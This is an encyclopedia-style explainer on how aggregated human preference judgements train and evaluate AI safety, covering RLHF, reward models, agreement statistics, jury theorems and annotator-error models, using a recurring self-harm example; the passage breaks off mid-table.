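# Aggregated human preference judgements as a signal for AI safety training and evaluation

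## How human judgements become a training signal

Aggregated human preference judgements are the combined answers of many people to questions such as "which of these two replies is safer?" or "how harmful is this request?" AI developers put these questions to raters, people who label, score or compare AI outputs, usually for pay. They combine the answers by voting, averaging, or fitting one statistical model to all of them. Developers use the result to train AI systems to behave safely and to measure how safely they behave. The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

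Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models that summarise text. Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for chat assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, added a separate set of judgements about harm.

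### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

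Suppose a user writes that they hurt themselves when they feel overwhelmed, and asks what they could do instead. A language model writes two replies. Reply A is warm and practical, and suggests holding ice cubes until the urge passes. Reply B asks whether the user is having thoughts of suicide and encourages them to contact a crisis line or a friend they trust. A rater reads both and must pick the safer one. Say the rater picks A because it answers the question.

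The developer stores that click as a preference pair: the prompt (here, the user's message), the two replies, and a label showing that the rater preferred A. The rater's reasons are not recorded, and other information is usually lost too. Anthropic's 2022 screen let raters mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of two replies. The other reply then counted as the better one, even if it was also harmful.

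The same researchers largely let raters follow their own intuitions about what "harmful" means. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. But the team found that the crowd was small, with roughly 20 people producing about 80% of the data.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per screen by asking raters to rank between four and nine replies at once. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 preference pairs, but these are not independent judgements. As a result, when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit, matching the examples it had seen at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together solved the problem.

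To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), it reads:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred reply, $y^{-}$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The first reply's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose the first.

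Training then searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^{+}) - r_\phi(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the pair adds 0.31 to the total before averaging when the rater chose A, and 1.31 when the rater chose B. If ten raters judge the same pair and seven choose A, the loss for those ten labels is lowest when A scores about 0.85 points above B, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The fitted gap between the scores therefore reflects how raters split, which does not necessarily match how much safer one reply is.

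The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change the result, so no point on the scale marks where a reply becomes safe. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the replies their raters had written averaged zero. That zero is a convention and carries no information about harm.

In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty. Leaving aside an optional extra term, they maximised the average of

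$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same for the model before this step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. If enough raters chose as the one above did, the trained model will offer ice cubes to users in conversations that no rater ever read.

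*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still relies on the raters' choices and assumes that they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### What raters record, and where their answers merge

Pairwise choices work well for judgements that people find easy to make but hard to explain. They don't show whether either reply was acceptable, because a rater who finds both replies to the self-harm question dangerous still has to pick one.

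A safe-or-unsafe label fixes that problem but requires a threshold between safe and unsafe. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters a series of yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. They had first asked the broader question of whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the text.

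The third common form is a score, such as a harm rating from 0 to 100. A rater might give reply A a 20 and reply B a 10, which records both that A is more harmful and by how much. Scores only combine well if raters use the scale the same way, and one rater can easily give a 60 to a reply that another would give a 30.

Aggregation (any rule that turns several raters' judgements into one label, score or reward) can happen in two different places, whatever form the judgements take. One is the single item. If five raters judge the self-harm pair and three choose A, the developer records A as the majority label, the label that most raters chose. The two dissenting votes are lost unless somebody decides to keep them. If the raters gave scores instead, the developer would take the mean.

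Aggregation can also happen inside the reward model. Only one rater labels each item, and the developer fits a single set of scores to all the items together. When some raters favour practical tips and others favour referral to a professional, the scores fitted across thousands of related prompts are a compromise between them. Most of the aggregation behind InstructGPT was of this kind, because most comparisons had only one rater for cost reasons.

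A developer who collects five labels on one item can see whether raters disagree about it. With one label on each of five similar items, the developer cannot tell whether differing labels come from disagreement between raters or from real differences between the items. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labels could help to locate the areas where raters disagree. To test whether the pooled scores carried over to new people, they split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they had trained on. So the models had learned something that raters shared, at least within a team of about 40 people that one company had hired and screened.

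The same kinds of judgement are also used for evaluation. The main measure in the InstructGPT work was how often raters preferred a model's answers to a baseline model's. Anthropic's researchers had raters chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into Elo scores. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and its formula has the same logistic shape as Bradley-Terry.

Using the same raters for training and evaluation can hide their shared mistakes. In the InstructGPT project, one hired team supplied the training comparisons and carried out the main evaluations, although it prioritised helpfulness in training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If such a team shares a mistaken belief about self-harm, it trains the model to repeat that belief and then rates the model highly for doing so. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group who had produced no training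 data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Using a second group guards against the quirks of particular raters, but much less against a belief that most people hold.

### Agreeing and being right

These are separate problems of reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, by the same raters or others, give the same result. Validity is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure, which here is the safety of a behaviour.

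If nine in ten raters choose the reply that suggests ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, and choose it again a month later, their judgement is very reliable. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such substitution methods as clinically contested and says research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that the newer model suggests them less often. Contested methods are not necessarily wrong, and some clinicians may well side with the raters, but the raters' agreement does not help settle whether the methods work.

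*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a plainer case. The researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest replies. Raters still often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click. This error is systematic, meaning that it points the same way across raters, so hiring ten times as many people who do not click on links would only increase confidence in the same wrong label.

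Reliability still matters, because labels that vary randomly between raters cannot track safety or anything else. It is also much easier to measure than validity, since a developer can compute agreement from the labels alone but needs an outside standard to check validity.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

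$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned "safe" and "unsafe" at their usual rates without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Take two raters who each mark 5% of items unsafe, but who coincide on only 1% of items. Out of 100 items:

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
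|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 1: safe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 1 + 91 = 92 items, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

The reason is that unsafe labels are rare. Nearly all of the agreement comes from items that both raters labelled safe, and two people who label almost everything safe will almost always agree. A rater who clicked "safe" on all 100 items without reading them would agree with Rater 1 on 95, more than the 92 on which the two actual raters agreed, but would have a kappa of 0. If safe and unsafe labels were equally common, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Even without calculating kappa, the table shows poor agreement on the items a safety team cares about. Of the nine items that at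 least one rater flagged, both flagged only one.

Kappa also changes with the mix of items, even when the raters stay the same. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. On a test set that is half unsafe, they agree 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. On a stream where 2% of items are unsafe, their raw agreement rises to 90%, but their kappa falls to 0.18. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, and a low kappa on rare harms does not prove that the raters were careless. It helps to report how often a second rater confirms an unsafe label, which in the table is one time in five.

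The correction for chance agreement is simpler for pairwise choices, because two raters who guess will agree half the time if they favour neither position on the screen. The roughly 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.46.

Other coefficients extend the idea. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

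$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. For the table above it also comes to 0.16. Alpha is popular for safety data because it copes with gaps, where different raters have seen different items, and because it can take account of distance, so that harm scores of 40 and 45 count as a smaller disagreement than 40 and 90.

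For numerical scores, researchers also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. If real differences contribute a variance of 200 to a set of 0 to 100 harm scores, and raters' habits and random slips contribute another 300, the ICC is 200/500, or 0.4. Averaging five raters per item cuts the 300 to 60, which raises the ICC to 200/260, or about 0.77. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to single ratings or to averages. It also depends on how consistent differences between raters are treated. If one rater always scores 20 points above another, an ICC for consistency excludes the offset, while an ICC for absolute agreement includes it as error. A safety team that blocks everything scored above 50 needs the ICC for absolute agreement, because the offset can change which items are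 blocked.

None of these coefficients can detect a mistake that all the raters make. Raters who shared the same mistaken belief about ice cubes could still have a kappa of 1.

### Where human labels enter in 2026

Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Instruction tuning teaches the format of a good answer, RLHF and related methods handle preferences that are hard to write down, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. No program can check whether a reply to a distressed person was safe the way it can check a sum, so this part of safety work still relies on judgement. Sometimes that judgement comes from another AI model applying written rules, an approach associated with *Constitutional AI* (2022).

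Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers both training and evaluation. Specialists have a larger role in its tests of longer conversations. Policy experts inside the company describe a user with certain aims and tactics, a Claude model plays that user, and grading follows a rubric for each risk area. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the chat) and in 94% on Anthropic's consumer app, which had one. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points respectively. The experts also reviewed transcripts and noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping. Anthropic changed the system prompt before launch to counter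 this, based on the judgement of a few specialists without a vote among raters.

OpenAI also evaluates its models against written policy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores difficult conversations mainly by the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stay within the company's safety policies. People supply some of the hard cases through real use and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI lists human trainers among the training data sources for its GPT-5.6 models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors also create data, some of it with experienced professionals. That description could include preference labels but does not mention them.

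Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card states that its safety results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. For the company's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, however, staff reviewed the content that automated tests had flagged and concluded that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. Its *Gemini Omni Flash* card mentions both automated and human evaluations during development.

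People still do much of the judging at all three companies, but an ordinary rater's vote is now one input alongside expert review, written policies and automated graders. When developers rely on combined ratings, they make three assumptions. The first is that raters hold a judgement at all, which would be false of a rater who picks the ice-cube reply today and the crisis-line reply tomorrow. The second is that the task captures that judgement, but a rater who thinks both replies are dangerous can't record that view if the only options are A and B. The third is that combining many ratings shows which reply is safer, which fails if nine raters in ten make the same mistake.

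## When a majority is more accurate than one rater

A developer who replaces five raters' answers with one majority label relies on an old argument. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785 as a theory of decisions by vote, and it now goes by the name of the Condorcet jury theorem. It has three premises:

1. One of the two possible answers is correct.
2. Every rater picks the correct answer with the same probability $p$, which is above one half.
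3. Raters err independently, so one rater's mistake on an item gives no clue about whether another rater also got it wrong.

If all three hold, adding raters (two at a time, to avoid ties) always makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of raters $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

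Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ raters are right. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of items and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

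The bottom row shows the theorem in reverse. When raters are wrong more often than right, voting makes the labels worse.

These figures average over close and lopsided votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right when it wins by $d$ votes as $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$, where $p$ is each rater's accuracy. With raters who are 70% accurate, a 5–0 vote is right 99% of the time and a 4–1 vote 93%. A 3–2 vote is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one person. With five such raters, 44% of items would split 3–2.

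If unsafe items are rare, the majority's accuracy also depends on which answer wins. Suppose 5% of items are unsafe and raters are 70% accurate on both safe and unsafe items. A 3–2 vote for "unsafe" is then correct only 11% of the time, because most such votes are on safe items, which are far more numerous. Even a unanimous vote of five for "unsafe" is correct only 78% of the time.

### Whether there is a correct answer

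For the two replies about self-harm, "which reply is safer?" could mean which one leads to less harm for people who follow its advice, which one better follows the company's policy, or which one most people would find acceptable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and "correct" means something different in each.

Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to judge. Coyne sees InstructGPT's raters this way, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also selected raters by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. A label is then correct if it matches what the researchers would have chosen.

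Raters' judgements may instead serve as evidence. Coyne interprets Anthropic's 2022 project this way because the project largely let raters decide what "harmful" meant. Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority label when the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a coping method reduces self-harm. If the evidence is about what a community finds offensive, Coyne argues for keeping the percentages, because the developer wants to know how the community is split, such as 60–40.

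In the third role, raters have authority, like a small legislature that represents the public. Their vote can settle a question that has no correct answer, but the case for following it depends on fairness and on who the raters are, not on accuracy.

For an answer to count as correct in a jury theorem, whatever makes it correct must only be independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* makes this point in reply to the common objection that moral questions have no correct answers, and adds that a standard constructed by a society is enough if it existed before the vote. By that test, a written safety policy can supply correct answers as long as nobody derives it from the votes. The entry considers ambiguous questions the more common problem in political votes, and they are a problem in rating tasks too. If one rater applies company policy and another asks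 what would offend the public, they are answering different questions.

### How much a hundred raters are worth

Raters can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. They read the same reply under the same instructions, and a confident tone that misleads one will probably mislead others. Statisticians measure how strongly raters' errors are related with the correlation $r$, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when raters always fail on the same items. If two raters are each wrong on 30% of items, they will both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors are independent, but on about 13% if the correlation is 0.2.

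*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of what such a crowd is worth. If one vote has variance $v$, the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $v/n$. With correlation $r$ the variance is larger by a factor of $1+(n-1)r$. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would vary just as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

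If raters' errors have a correlation of $r = 0.2$, a hundred raters are equivalent to about five independent ones, since $100/(1 + 99 \times 0.2) \approx 4.8$. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is five here.

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of AI judges, which now do some of the work that raters did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided only two effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were equivalent to about two votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They also raised the accuracy of some panels of five or seven models by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones. This worked because the strong models they removed had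 largely duplicated one another.

Estimating $r$ takes care because two raters who never make a mistake give identical labels, which correlate perfectly even though the raters share no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for items with the same true answer. A developer needs some trusted labels to do this before working out how many independent raters the crowd is equivalent to.

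The effective number also describes the spread of the average vote, which does not determine how often the majority is right. Five independent raters with 70% accuracy reach 84%. A hundred raters with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.2 can do better or worse than that, depending on how their errors coincide. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives an example in which all voters copy one shared answer with probability $r$ and otherwise judge independently. With $r = 0.2$, the majority of a hundred such raters would be right about 94% of the time, because it is almost always right when they judge independently.

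*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) instead has the chance of being right vary smoothly from item to item. The same hundred raters would then reach only about 81% accuracy. In the paper's data on trading signals from AI models, the errors of three signals correlated at 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

Some theorems in favour of majority voting hold even when raters are partly dependent on each other. In a classic model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each rater copies an opinion leader with probability $c$ and otherwise judges correctly with probability $p$. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is still right with probability $(1-c)p$. If that is above one half, a large enough group will outvote the leader. For raters who are 70% accurate on their own, this works as long as each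 copies less than about 29% of the time. Copying does less damage when each rater copies or not separately than when the whole group follows the same cue.

### Harms that most raters miss

Raters' errors may well still be independent if items are considered one at a time, with everything the raters have in common held fixed, including a reply's misleading tone. But on an item with a misleading tone, each rater may be more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dilemma, because taking more shared causes into account makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that raters are competent on every item.

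In a hypothetical dataset, raters are right 80% of the time on nine items in ten. On the rest, where the harm is subtle, they are right only 30% of the time.

| Raters per item | Correct on ordinary items | Correct on subtle items | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 86% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% | 90% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 2% | 90% |

Moving from one rater to a majority vote of 25 raises overall accuracy from 75% to 90%, but the wrong label on subtle items goes from likely to nearly certain. A team that tracks only overall accuracy would see only the improvement. With one rater per item, 30% of the subtle harms enter the dataset with the correct label, and a reward model might learn something from them. Voting among 25 raters removes almost all of those correct labels.

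In this example, the raters' errors correlate at 0.12 across the whole dataset because the raters find the same items misleading, even though no rater copies another.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem for such cases in 2013. It requires only that raters tend to be competent, not that they are competent on every item. This means that accuracy a given distance above 50% must be at least as common as accuracy the same distance below it. Larger groups are still more accurate, but only up to a ceiling. That ceiling is the share of items on which raters are usually right plus half the share on which they are at chance, which comes to 90% in the example.

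This result is weaker than Condorcet's but more believable. It supports paying for several raters when most errors are careless slips, or when raters would answer differently on another day. It is no reason to trust the majority on items below the ceiling, which may be the ones a safety team most needs to get right. The theorem also doesn't show how many such items there are in real safety data. In DICES, a public collection of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety, the majority conflicts with expert labels 34% of the time, although the experts may be wrong in some of those cases.

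### From agreement to accuracy

If the premises hold, a developer can work out raters' accuracy from how often they agree. On a question with two answers, two independent raters of accuracy $p$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% therefore implies an accuracy of about 84%, with both raters right on roughly 70% of items and both wrong on roughly 3%. The equation also has a second solution, 16%, because raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often. Choosing 84% assumes that the raters are right more often than wrong, which agreement alone can't establish.

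Three early projects published agreement rates. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the raters who produced training data for OpenAI's later InstructGPT. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, although only the first group had taken a screening test. Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement. They called this poor and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

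| Comparison | Agreement | Accuracy if the premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: raters with each other | 72% | 83% |
| InstructGPT: training raters with each other | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT: second group with each other | 77.3% | 87% |
| Anthropic 2022: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 75% |

The last row also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. A majority vote of five crowdworkers would then be right 73% of the time, compared with 90% if both groups were 75% accurate.

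Anthropic had no majority votes to use, because each crowdworker chose between replies in their own conversation. Errors could cancel out only inside the reward model, and there is a hint that some did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices.

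The summarisation project allows a more direct test of the theorem. On comparisons with enough shared labels, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. The theorem's premises predict almost the same gain. If raters and researchers are both 83% accurate, a majority of three is about 92% accurate and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. This suggests that random mistakes largely cancelled out, in a task with few of the things that mislead raters in safety data. The test cannot detect a mistake that the researchers shared with their raters. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

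The measured gain from voting is useful because the same agreement rate could come from a dataset where voting doesn't help. Suppose that 46% of items are obvious and everyone gets them right, while each rater tosses a coin on the rest. Raters would agree 73% of the time, but their accuracy would also be 73%, and voting would add nothing. If raters are equally able and err independently on any given item, 73% agreement implies an accuracy of at most 84%. In the example with subtle harms, raters agree 67% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 79%, but the true figure is 75%.

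Difficulty varied in the summarisation project. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Agreement among the researchers reached about 95% on cases they had discussed. Under the formula, that would imply an accuracy of 97%, but the formula assumes independent judgements, and people who have discussed an item are no longer independent. Discussion may have corrected their errors or spread them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that correction is more likely, because people usually judge better after sharing their reasons, although they sometimes share misleading evidence.

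More recent figures for a safety task look better. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) examined ConvAbuse, a dataset in which eight raters judged how abusive conversations with chatbots were. Pairs of raters agreed 84.4% of the time after the researchers reduced the scale to three levels, though this could partly reflect a large share of plainly harmless conversations. On MT-Bench, where 65 raters compared the answers of six AI models and could declare a tie, agreement was only 53%. The formula above does not apply to either figure because it assumes two possible answers.

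### Estimating each rater's errors

Real raters differ in accuracy. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. Extensions of the theorem show that the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if its members are competent on average, but adding a rater is no longer guaranteed to help.

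The remedy is to weight the votes. For independent raters whose accuracy is known, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is 2.2 for the 90% rater and 0.4 for each of the others. The better rater then outvotes the other two. Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. A method that Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates them from the labels, together with the true answers. In a simple version it goes like this:

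1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they say "unsafe" when the provisional answer is "unsafe", and how often when it is "safe". Also estimate the overall share of unsafe items.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Estimate the rates again from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

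The third step uses Bayes' rule. In the notation of Bonagiri and colleagues, the probability that item $i$ has true label $c$ is

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{ir}]}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the share of items with label $c$, $y_{ir}$ is the label that rater $r$ gave, and $\pi_r[c, y_{ir}]$ is the chance that this rater gives that label when the truth is $c$.

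Suppose that 20% of items are unsafe. Rater 1 catches 90% of them, Raters 2 and 3 each catch 40%, and all three wrongly flag 5% of safe items. On one item, Rater 1 says "unsafe" and the others say "safe". The weight for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648, and the weight for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361, so the item has a 64% probability of being unsafe, even though the majority called it safe. In the next round, it counts as 0.64 of an unsafe item that Raters 2 and 3 missed and 0.36 of a safe item that Rater 1 wrongly flagged.

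Estimating separate error rates for safe and unsafe items helps because a lenient rater and a strict one can have the same overall accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters whose errors depended on the true answer. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Weighting raters by overall reliability did no better than majority voting.

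None of this helps when raters share a blind spot. Step 3 multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer. Bonagiri and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their own method, which builds on the same model. Suppose half of all items are unsafe, and five raters are each estimated to be right 80% of the time on safe and unsafe items alike. If four of them call a subtly harmful item "safe", the calculation gives a 98.5% probability that it is safe. It also counts the fifth rater's correct answer as a likely false alarm, so a specialist who noticed every subtle harm could get a poor score for doing so.

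*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same failure among AI models that check claims. It uses Dawid-Skene to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would agree on a false answer. The measured rate could exceed this ceiling because the method can count agreement on a false answer as evidence that the answer is true.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied Dawid-Skene to the human safety ratings in both parts of DICES. The method gave one of the two labels a probability above 99% for 92% of items in the larger part and 98% in the smaller. Yet it also estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation as safe only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli attributes these results to Dawid-Skene treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but concedes that someone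 who believes each item has a single true answer could see the confident labels as the intended result. That defence requires raters' errors to be independent. If they are not, the 99% is not a trustworthy probability.

A later model, GLAD, also accounts for the difficulty of each item. In GLAD, as presented in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a rater with ability $\alpha$ labels an item correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where a higher $\beta$ means an easier item. A negative $\beta$ would describe an item that misleads able raters more than weak ones. But when able raters mostly say "safe", the labels are equally consistent with a safe item with a positive $\beta$ and an unsafe item with a negative $\beta$ of the same size. Choosing between them requires information from outside the votes, such as a clinician's judgement of the reply.

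## What a rater's answer reflects

Calculations of accuracy assume that all raters are answering the same question and have an answer to give. A label alone doesn't show whether they do. Go back to the user who asks what to do instead of self-harm, with reply A suggesting ice cubes and reply B encouraging contact with a crisis line or a friend. Five raters might choose A as the safer reply for quite different reasons:

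1. One skimmed reply B or clicked the wrong button. That label is a slip.
2. One has no opinion, but cannot reach the next item without choosing.
3. One had never considered the matter and formed a judgement on the spot, helped along by A's warm tone.
4. One took "safer" to mean "less likely to upset the user", when the developer meant "less likely to end in injury".
5. One firmly believes that people in distress should get practical help before a referral, and would say the same next year.

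The developer receives five identical labels.

Survey researchers and psychologists have studied most of these cases for decades. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on that work to question whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences. They start with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

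A judgement formed on the spot has more content, but it is unstable because people build it from whatever comes to mind. In experiments, people choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score, or change their choice when a "90% survival rate" becomes a "10% mortality rate". A rater who thinks of tone on Monday and clinical risk on Tuesday may pick option A and then option B, although both considerations are relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if this rater would pick A in 75% of settings, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A.

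Raters can differ consistently in how they interpret a question. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Raters who interpret a question differently can also happen to give the same answer. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined people's reasons for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13% of the data, raters understood the text differently but still gave the same label.

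*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from subjectivity or from several plausible answers, and argues that developers should not discard it. The argument is strong when raters disagree because they have different settled values or because a text has two readings. It is much weaker when the disagreement comes from slips, and non-attitudes (answers from raters who have no real opinion) contain no information about safety.

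### Asking again, and allowing more time

Two thought experiments help separate the five cases. In one, the same rater sees the same item many times, with no memory of earlier answers, and the developer records that rater's most common choice. In the other, every rater is perfectly attentive and has unlimited time. The table shows whether a disagreement between two raters would remain in each experiment.

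| Source of the disagreement | After many repeats | With full attention and unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | No | No |
| No opinion | No, unless a rater has a habit such as picking the first reply | Usually |
| A judgement formed on the spot | Sometimes | Sometimes |
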